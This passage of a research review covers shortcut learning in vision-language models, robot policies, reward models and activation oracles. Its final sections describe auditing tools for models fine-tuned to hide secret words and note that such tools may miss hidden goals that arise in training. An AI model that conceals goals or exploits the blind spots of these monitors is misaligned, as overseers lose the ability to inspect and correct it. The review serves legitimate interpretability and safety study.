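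Singla and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, once for each version of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on 100 held-out images. On questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The reward also covered formatting, which they acknowledge may explain part of the gain on the held-out images. They did not train a version without images. Since the geometry model gained so much from training without images, their results show that the training worked but not that the model learned to use the images.

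### Keeping the task learnable

Making the image necessary usually makes a task harder. Once a model can't guess from the text, it may give so few right answers that reinforcement learning has little to reward. Sampling more responses helps somewhat. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer 15% of the time, compared with 5% for a group of five. But each extra response takes computing time, and sampling more doesn't help if the model never succeeds.

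Ye and colleagues trained on scenes with fewer points than the test scenes, which made the task easier without making it guessable. Asking simpler questions about the same image can also help. At the start of training, 88% to 89% of the groups of answers to "which point is lowest" contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 58% to 67% for the full question.

A developer may not need to train on the full question. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on two separate questions that each required the image, one asking for the coordinates of a named point and the other for the name of the lowest point. The model could then find the lowest point's coordinates in 70.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% after training on that question directly.

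Supervised training, which MIME uses, avoids the problem of missing rewards because it gives the model the right answer. It can still work poorly if the input no longer determines that answer, as when all the example labels are hidden.

A dataset made only of specially built questions has a different drawback. Ye and colleagues mixed their coordinate questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K, a public collection of image questions for reinforcement learning, and trained for 30 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

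| Share of coordinate questions in training | Coordinates in 20-point scenes | Ordinary questions from ViRL39K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| None | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| Two thirds | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| All | 80.0 | 41.9 |

Most of the visual gain remained when only one third of the training questions required the image. On ordinary questions, the model did about as well as it had before training, but about three points worse than it did when trained on ordinary questions alone. Each mixture had only one run, so the best share is uncertain.

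The loss at 100% came mainly from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% before training to 32.5%. None of the coordinate questions were multiple-choice, so the model may have lost its ability to handle that format.

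## Why do instructed robots act on what they see rather than on what they are told?

Vision-language models often answer from the question without using the image. Instructed robots usually do the opposite, relying on the image instead of the instruction, because of how people record robot data. As Lian and colleagues point out, an operator typically steers the arm through one task many times in the same scene before moving on to another, so a model can usually infer the task from the scene alone.

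### Training without any instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy on data from which they had deleted all the instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the policy could recognise the task by sight.

They repeated the experiment with two large collections of real recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. Training loss reached 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss without instructions was about 60% higher, so the instructions did add something, although the paper calls the two losses comparable. The difference was much larger when they tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings. The policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded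 there, while an ordinary policy of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time.

One remedy, LangForce, runs each training example through the model twice. In both passes, 64 extra tokens collect the information that the model uses to produce movements. In the first pass, these tokens come before the instruction, so they have access only to the image. In the second, they come after it and have access to both. The model learns to predict the movements in both passes, and training also rewards it when the extra tokens help it predict the instruction.

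LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv to 66.5%, but it is not clear why. The tokens used for the reward come from the first pass, so they can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Training a policy without instructions shows how well it can do from what it sees, but not whether a policy trained with instructions follows them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three policies trained with instructions on LIBERO. They kept the familiar scenes but asked for 50 other tasks that were possible in them, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. The table gives success rates in percent.

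| Model | Usual tasks, with instructions | Usual tasks, no instructions | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

When the instruction asked for something else, π0 still did the scene's usual task 45% of the time. Deleting the instruction wouldn't have revealed this, because π0's success rate of 18.5% without instructions suggests that it seldom relied on the scene. That rate may be low because the missing instruction was unfamiliar input that disrupted π0 in other ways.

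In 15 of the tasks, Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the robot usually picked up in that scene. Average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had caused many of the failures. The robots still failed 60% of the time without it, probably in part because they had never practised these tasks.

They also tried to strengthen the instruction's effect without retraining. At each step, the robot computes one movement with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and carries out

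a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

One way to make a robot follow instructions more closely is to multiply the change an instruction makes to its movement by a factor ω. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 6 cm to the left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. With ω = 3, that shift becomes 12 cm, so the arm moves 2 cm to the right. In the best version, the movement without the instruction, a₀, comes from a separately trained policy that never sees instructions. Success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7% for π0.5, but only from 0.4% to 2.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. The method has little to amplify when an instruction barely changes the movement.

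### Causal confusion

Robots that take no instructions can learn shortcuts too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the forerunner of this research. Causal confusion means that a policy matches an expert's actions without learning what caused them.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes how this affects self-driving cars that use their own recent motion as a cue. The network can work out the driver's last action from past frames and repeat it. A car that has stopped at a red light may therefore stay there after the light turns green.

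One remedy makes the intended feature easier to use. A first network estimates the right action from the newest frame alone, and the main network gets this estimate along with all the frames. The main network could still copy the last action, but using the estimate is an easier way to lower the loss.

A curve-fitting experiment tested the idea. The training points came from 1.5x⁵ + 2x for x between 0 and 1, where 1.5x⁴ + 2x has almost the same values. When a small network got x⁵ as an extra input, its predictions for x between 1 and 2 followed the x⁵ curve. When it got x⁴ instead, they followed the x⁴ curve, although all the training points came from the x⁵ curve.

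### Many separate datasets

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many labs. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open one when Xing and colleagues studied it in 2025, has over a million recordings. They found that each of the 27 sub-datasets they analysed had far less visual variety than common image datasets, and that the sub-datasets hardly overlapped, which they call fragmentation. They also asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

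They explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose two labs share no tasks and no camera angles, and each lab films all its tasks from all its angles. The normalised mutual information between task and angle, which runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for fully dependent, is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and the angles within each lab, in bits. If each lab has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

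Without the normalisation, the angle provides one bit about the task in both cases, because it always reveals the lab. Variety within a lab raises the information that the instruction adds to the angle from zero to two bits, so the robot has to use the instruction to choose among that lab's tasks. But it can still use the angle to rule out the other lab's tasks unless the two datasets overlap.

Xing and colleagues created such an overlap in their experiment with two tasks and two camera positions by adding recordings of a third object from both positions. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%, and they no longer saw the robot follow the camera position. When they instead generated views from the other camera, success rose to 55%.

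The larger gain is surprising because adding the third object left the original pairings unchanged. The robot could still have matched every recording by relying on the instruction for the third object and the camera position for the other two. That rule is more complicated than always following the instruction, which may be why the robot didn't learn it.

### The same data with different backbones

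Whether a robot acts on what it sees or what it is told depends on its backbone as well as its training data. The backbone is the pretrained vision-language model that a vision-language-action model usually starts from. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA with different backbones on the same data, in which each of two tasks had its own camera angle. When the angles were swapped, SmolVLA with its usual backbone never followed the angle instead of the instruction, but with the previous version of that backbone it did so in 45% of episodes when the angles differed most. Of all the backbones tested, SmolVLA followed the angle most often with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores but also a high shortcut rate, so general ability is a poor guide to how often a model will take the shortcut.

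They also developed a way to predict the shortcut rate without running the robot. For each familiar pairing of task and angle, they average the model's internal representation of the action at the start of an episode. Call the average for the pairing with the instructed task c_task, and the average for the pairing with the current camera angle c_cue. If h is the representation for a swapped pairing, its action margin is

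m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

If the two averages are 10 units apart and the representation h is 8 units from the task's average and 2 from the cue's, the margin m is 0.6. A positive margin means h is closer to the task that the camera angle suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angles, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate.

Researchers blocked one input at a time in each layer of three models and used the margin to see which input moved the representation. In the early layers of all three, the image pushed it towards the wrong task. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in the models that took the shortcut more often.

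### Task scrubbing

Task scrubbing, their remedy, makes the task harder to identify from the model's visual features. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the task from these features. Normally, gradient descent would adjust both the classifier and the visual layers to improve the prediction. Task scrubbing reverses the gradient where it enters the visual layers, so the classifier learns to recognise the task while the visual layers change to make this harder. The model still trains on the recorded movements, so the visual layers have to keep the information needed to move the arm.

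The table shows results for the two tasks with the most different camera angles, in percent, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Followed the camera angle | Succeeded on swapped pairings | Succeeded on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
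| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

These are averages over three training runs. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the robot still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. In another test, a real robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and both the cup's color and a towel in the background revealed the task during training. Scrubbing raised the success rate of SmolVLA with the older backbone from 0% to 100% on 40 swapped trials.

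Scrubbing leaves the task information in the visual features, where a new probe trained afterwards could still detect it. Gerigk and colleagues think these features change too much during training for the policy to rely on them, making the instruction the more stable guide.

Simply penalising attention to the image worked less well. It gave the instruction over 90% of the measured influence on the action representation in every model, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped episodes.

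Scrubbing requires a task label for every recording, and the researchers have tested it with only two tasks at a time. They also chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by checking success on swapped pairings, so a developer can train without conflict examples but still needs them to tune the method.

### Adding instructions that the robot could have followed

The most direct change to the data is to give one scene several instructions, each with its own movement. Recording them all is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generated them from existing recordings of wheeled robots:

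1. A program splits each recording where the robot turns and labels each piece with a basic command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. The researchers train a small policy to carry out these commands.
3. At each split, a vision-language model proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed, together with the basic command that would start it. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the proposal might be to go to the door, starting with "turn left".
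4. The small policy generates the movement for that command, and the new instruction and movement join the training data.

The small policy avoids the shortcut because its labels come from the movements. The same hallway can appear with "turn left" or "turn right", so the policy has to use the command.

On 27 navigation tasks, the added data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The data also doubled a robot arm's success rate when there were other objects on the table. It made little difference when there were no other objects and the image was enough to identify the task.

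Human judges found only about 70% of the added instructions correct. In the most common error, the generated movement would probably have caused a collision. The generated movements last only eight steps, about two seconds, because there are no images from the route the robot didn't take. In morning tests, success fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot, which often failed to resume its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images or the robot's slow reactions may be the reason.

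In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used existing movements instead of generating new ones. Their simulated robots learned to put a cube on a plate from demonstrations in which the cube and the plate always had the same color. With four colors, the demonstrations left out 12 of the 16 possible color combinations. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models succeeded on 99% to 100% of the demonstrated combinations but on only 1% to 8% of the others.

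Suppose a recording shows the robot carrying a blue cube to the blue plate. When the researchers change the instruction to ask for the green plate, the image no longer has a matching movement. They therefore train the model to represent what the arm has to do next separately from what it sees. The new instruction supplies the next step ("place on green"), and a recording of the robot placing a cube on the green plate supplies the image and the movement.

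This raised success on the missing combinations to between 64% and 84%, and on a real robot from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60. It works only if every part of the new task appears somewhere in the demonstrations. Removing a visual shortcut may not explain all of the improvement, because the two colors in each training instruction always matched. A robot could also have read the cube's color and ignored the plate's.

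### Distractors, captions and failed attempts

With PerturBot, Liu and colleagues made three changes to 500 demonstrations in which a real robot puts a named object into a named container. The first change uses an image editor to add a distracting object to some of the wrist camera's images. The recorded movement must still be correct after the edit. If the editor puts a mug between the gripper and an apple, the recorded arm still goes straight to the apple, so the example teaches the robot to hit the mug. The researchers therefore reject any edit that blocks the path, hides the target or would require a different grasp. Adding distractors that kept clear of the path raised success from 42% to 52%, while placing them randomly resulted in 40% success.

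The second change adds detailed captions that name the action, the object and its position. In simulation, a robot trained with the full method followed a changed verb in 71% of trials, compared with 45% without the captions. On the real robot, paraphrases and longer captions without useful detail hardly helped.

The third change adds pieces of 200 random movements and 200 deliberately failed attempts. Each piece has a label describing what the robot actually does in it. For example, the label for a piece of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might be "move the empty gripper left and open it".

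The table compares these changes with simpler alternatives. Success comes with the half-width of its 95% interval.

| Training data or input | Success, % | Reached for the distractor, % | Lifted after an empty grasp, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 42 ± 14 | 68 | 82 |
| Noise and dropout | 44 ± 14 | 60 | 82 |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48 ± 14 | 66 | 80 |
| No wrist camera | 26 ± 12 | 12 | 88 |
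| Distractors only | 52 ± 14 | 36 | 80 |
| Captions only | 54 ± 14 | 62 | 78 |
| Random and failed movements only | 56 ± 14 | 64 | 44 |
| All three changes | 84 ± 10 | 20 | 24 |

Each success rate comes from the same 50 test cases, so one case is two percentage points. The rise from 42% to 48% with twice the data is three cases, which could easily be chance. The rise to 84% is 21 cases, which is much too large to be chance. The intervals account only for the choice of test cases, not for differences between training runs.

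A separate experiment with three training runs at each dataset size supports the main result. Ordinary training scored 30% with 125 demonstrations and 48% with 1,000, while the full method scored 48% and 96%. The full method therefore did as well with 125 demonstrations as ordinary training did with 1,000, although the demonstration count leaves out the random and failed movements.

Relabelling can't supply a movement that nobody recorded. The failed attempts include empty grasps, but the operators never tried again after them. After training, the robot lifted an empty gripper less often, but this doesn't mean it had learned to recover.

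### When the instruction overrides the image

A robot can also rely too heavily on its instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models they tested almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

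This test can't show whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or the instruction, since both were linked to that place. The researchers therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to where they usually picked something up in that scene. The two versions of π0 and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

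The instruction did change how the π models moved, but the models used the object's name to recall a memorised location, when they were meant to find the object in the image. The name and the image indicated the same location in training because the object was always where its name predicted.

This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly did the scene's usual task. But many of their instructions named objects that were never targets in LIBERO training, so the model had no memorised location for them.

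In π0.5, the instruction can affect the robot's movement by two routes. Image tokens can attend to the object's name and pass on its location, or action tokens can attend to the instruction directly. In the test with moved objects, Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the named object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model could therefore locate the object, but the direct route often overrode this information. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

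They then strengthened the effect of the route through the image and subtracted the effect of the direct route while the robot was running. On the full set of moved-object tests, π0.5 reached the right object 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Training a robot to depend more on its instructions can make it worse at handling moved objects. *APT* compares LangForce, which is trained this way, with π0.5. In the suite that varies the goal, LangForce succeeded 11% of the time when the instructions were changed, compared with 0% for π0.5, but only 4% of the time when objects were moved, compared with 38%. The two models also have different backbones and pretraining, so LangForce's training method may not explain the whole difference.

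To prevent both failures, a dataset has to vary the instruction within each scene and the object's position under each instruction. For the lab with the cup and the spoon, a fully crossed set has all eight combinations of two instructions, two camera angles and two object arrangements.

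## Do reward models and activation readers use the input they are meant to read?

Reward models and activation readers can give right answers without using the input they are meant to read. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to earn high scores, so a reward model that favors long answers will produce a language model that writes long answers. An activation reader answers questions about another model's internal state, such as whether it is hiding something. When a robot ignores its instruction, someone can see it pick up the wrong object. It is harder to notice when a reward model or activation reader ignores its input, because people mostly use these models where they can't easily check the answers.

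### Learning quality from pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where someone has marked the better one. The model scores both, and the margin m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The usual Bradley-Terry model takes the probability of the human choice to be 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss for each pair is

log(1 + e^(−m)).

The reward model's loss is the same as that of the two-feature model with the camera and the instruction, except that the features are now differences between two responses. If the better response is usually also the longer one, and length is easier to extract than accuracy, the reward model learns length first. It can learn to reward formatting and a confident tone instead of quality in the same way. The conflict examples are pairs in which the plainer response is better.

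The RM-Bench benchmark includes hard pairs, in which the correct response is concise and the wrong one has more detail and formatting. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct response in 89.3% of easy pairs but 52.6% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model based on Mistral 7B fell from 87.1% on easy pairs to 35.3% on hard ones, so it usually preferred the wrong response when that response had more detail and formatting.

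### Telling the judge what to reward

One remedy is to state the criterion for judging responses in the input. A customer service team may want brevity and a research team may want detail, so the ranking of the same two responses should reverse when the criterion changes. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 such criteria, or principles. For each combination of a prompt and a principle, they had ten language models write responses meant to follow the principle, and four models grade them to produce a ranked list. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 of these lists.

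On 50 new principles, the trained judge ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, up from 71.3% before training. A version of the judge trained and tested without the principles scored 67.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models whose grades defined the correct order.

That last figure is a partial-input baseline, and it is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so a judge can order many pairs correctly without knowing the principle. This is likely because the researchers generated new responses for each principle, and a strong model probably wrote the better response under most of them. A crossed design would rank the same responses under several principles, including opposite ones. If every pair appeared once under "be brief" and once under "give details", with the correct ranking reversed, a judge that ignored the principle would score exactly 50%.

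The training method mattered as well as the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same lists gave 62.3%, which is worse than no training.

On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave the trained judge a principle that put accuracy before style and length, and the judge scored 84.4% on the hard pairs. With the same principle, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on hard pairs and 76.4% on easy ones. The untrained model could already disregard style and length when instructed to, so training mainly improved its ability to recognise correct answers.

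### When the criterion may be wrong

Developers can also have a language model write a rubric, or checklist, for each prompt, but some of these rubrics are bad. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested judges on 300 hard RM-Bench pairs that each had a good and a bad rubric. A judge based on Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with the good ones and 49.3% with the bad ones. The judge clearly used its rubrics, but part of the gap comes from how GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and bad, which was based partly on how well they separated the right response from the wrong one.

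To train judges to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones, the researchers sampled 16 rubrics for each training pair and measured how each one changed the probability the judge gave to the right response. Suppose that probability is 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises it to 80% counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% counts as neither, because the judge would still choose correctly. The training data includes the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. The judge must label its rubric before choosing a response, and if the label is "misleading", it judges the pair again without the rubric.

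When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge based on Qwen3-8B dropped from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge dropped from 76% to 70%. Leaving the misleading rubrics out of training hurt more than removing any other component, although that version also used a different method to train the rubric writer.

A judge can choose the right response in this data without reading the rubric, because the right choice is the same under both rubrics. Only the label depends on the rubric, and the judge could produce it by first picking a response and then checking whether the rubric supports that choice. This training is acceptable when the rubric is only advice, but it is wrong for a judge that must follow a binding principle, because it teaches the judge to overrule that principle.

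### Editing the substance or the surface

Two other methods leave the criterion unstated and edit the responses, much as the crowd workers edited film reviews. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* edits one quality of a response at a time and adds tied pairs, most of which come from changing the question. For example, two responses about vaccines might appear under a question about chess. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

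½ log(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ log(1 + e^d),

which is lowest when d is zero.

The same two responses are now clearly ranked under their own question but not under the other question, so a reward model has to use the question to fit both cases. Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, when trained with this method, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training.

A reward model trained on ties under unrelated questions could still learn to score off-topic responses equally and otherwise prefer the longer one. A second kind of tie penalises this rule because both responses answer the question. The researchers made these ties by rewriting the rejected response to match the substance of the chosen one while keeping its own style. These ties gave the best results on a test with reworded and padded inputs, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.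 However, the rewrite may not match the substance exactly, which would make the tie label wrong.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit only the surface, and use the edits to weight the existing pairs instead of adding new ones. Simple rules strip formatting, filler and stock phrases from the chosen response. If s is the resulting change in the margin, plus a penalty if the preference flips, the pair's weight in training is

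max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair whose margin falls from 1.2 to 0.9 gets a weight of 0.7. If 5% of pairs conflict with a cue and keep their full weight, while all the others drop to the minimum of 0.1, the conflicting pairs make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, of the total weight. But reweighting can't create conflicting pairs if the data has none.

With Qwen3-4B, DynaCF raised accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. Calculating the weights just once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5%. Before training, the model has not learned the shortcuts that the weights are meant to detect.

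### Credit for missing content

A judge can also fail to check the response against a clear rubric. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

To measure how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted the content the rubric required, and the other deleted only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the responses without the required content and 93.1% of those without the generic statements. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. Both judges gave credit less often when the required content was missing, but still far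 too often.

In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores: whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three determines the credit. The method also adds a reward that doesn't depend on the judge's reading of the rubric. Before training, a language model turns facts from the reference answer into multiple-choice questions, and a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, tries to answer them from the question and options alone. The researchers keep only the questions it gets wrong. During training, the reader also sees the response, which earns a reward for each question the reader then answers correctly.

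This filter makes the response necessary only for that particular reader, so a developer who changed the reader would have to filter again.

On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score was 13.0 when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 10.6 with standard reinforcement learning. However, a different reinforcement learning method with an ordinary judge reached 13.3. Each result comes from one training run. Removing the three-part scoring from MetaRubric lowered the score by 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon did not test the method without the filtered questions, so it is unclear how much those questions help.

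### Asking questions about activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe can read activations but answers only one question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about activations in plain language.

An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, called the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

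h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then processes the prompt as usual. Its training data consists of about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the target's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations.

The researchers then tested oracles on models that had learned information through fine-tuning that was not in their input. Some of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

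### Text inversion

For many questions, an oracle can use the target model's activations to reconstruct the model's input text, then answer from that text without any other information about the model's internal state. Researchers call this text inversion. When an oracle answers correctly this way, an auditor learns nothing that they couldn't have learned from the prompt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared activation readers with a model that saw only the text. On a common set of test questions, the text-only model did as well or better. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the apparent successes of activation oracles to text inversion and notes that most of the oracles' training involves predicting tokens near the activation.

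*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) uses text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructs a short text from its final activation, and a second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. On questions about texts that Llama 3.1 8B had read, this method scored 60.8%, compared with 42.3% for an Activation Oracle. The model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards, so the advantage may be overstated. The result still shows that an oracle could answer many such questions through text inversion.

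The training data can't prevent the oracle from relying on the text. A model's text and weights together determine its activations, so for any one model, the activations add no information about the answer once the text is known. Karvonen and colleagues took all their training activations from the unmodified target model, so the text was always sufficient in principle. The activations can still save computation, for instance by holding the result of a calculation that the text only sets up. But the oracle is a copy of the target, so it may be able to redo the calculation.

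When a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, an activation reader can't find them in the input text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked an oracle that reads the model's activations for the person's favorite food or sport. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles must therefore have read some of the answers from the activations, although they missed most.

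### Questions that are hard to answer from the text

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. For example, a question might ask whether the target is about to abandon its current approach.

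They also built AObench, a set of tests for oracles. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the new questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five layers instead of one, training on more of the target's own writing and strengthening the added activations brought it to 0.435.

One of the tests gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in two different contexts. For example, the words "so the answer must be" might come from a geometry problem in one case and a chemistry problem in the other. An oracle that only identifies those words would give the same answer twice and fail. But the activations also carry information about the earlier text, so an oracle can pass by reconstructing that text. The test therefore doesn't rule out text inversion in general.

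The training questions have a similar weakness. Sonnet judged which ones were hard to answer from the text, whereas MetaRubric had its reader try each question before keeping it. Bauer and colleagues once trained a comparison model on the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence.

### Learning to ignore a word that is always there

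Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training oracles on fine-tuned models' activations can make them worse at reading those models, even though it seems like an obvious way to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five hidden words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The table shows how often different oracles named the hidden word, for copies trained only to give hints.

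| Oracle trained on | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different hidden word | 71% |
| A copy with the same hidden word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find other words. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. On models trained to refuse requests for the hidden word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

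A probe on the oracle's internal activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, so the oracle still had the information. Undoing its fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, so the training seems to have changed how the oracle turns what it reads into an answer.

The training data may explain this. Every oracle trained on the same questions and answers, and none of the answers depended on the hidden word. The "leaf" oracle therefore repeatedly received traces of "leaf" when "leaf" was not the answer, and it could lower its loss by learning to ignore them. This is another case of degeneracy. Bersia and Gaintseva tested one base model and five words, so the effect may be weaker in oracles trained on more varied secrets.

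### The same text with different hidden words

To separate text inversion from reading the target's internal state, a training set needs examples in which the text stays the same while the state and the right answer change. Suppose researchers fine-tune each model to have one of five equally common hidden words, have all the models read and write exactly the same text, and ask the oracle for the word. The text then gives no information about the word, so an oracle that relies on text inversion can't beat 20% accuracy. The activations can still reveal the word. Training also rewards the oracle for reporting it, because the word varies within the training data and is sometimes the right answer.

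An oracle could still take a shortcut by recognising each fine-tuned model from side effects of its training and recalling that model's hidden word. Bersia and Gaintseva note a similar problem with the probes that they trained and tested on activations from the same fine-tuned models. Researchers can make this shortcut less useful by training several models for each word in different ways, and can detect it by testing the oracle on models and words it has never seen. They also need models with no hidden word, for which the right answer is "none", so that the oracle doesn't learn to always name a word.

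Researchers can train an oracle to detect secrets they plant in a model, because they know the right answers. If a model develops a hidden goal during ordinary training, nobody has a label for it, so researchers have to assume that the oracle will detect such goals too.
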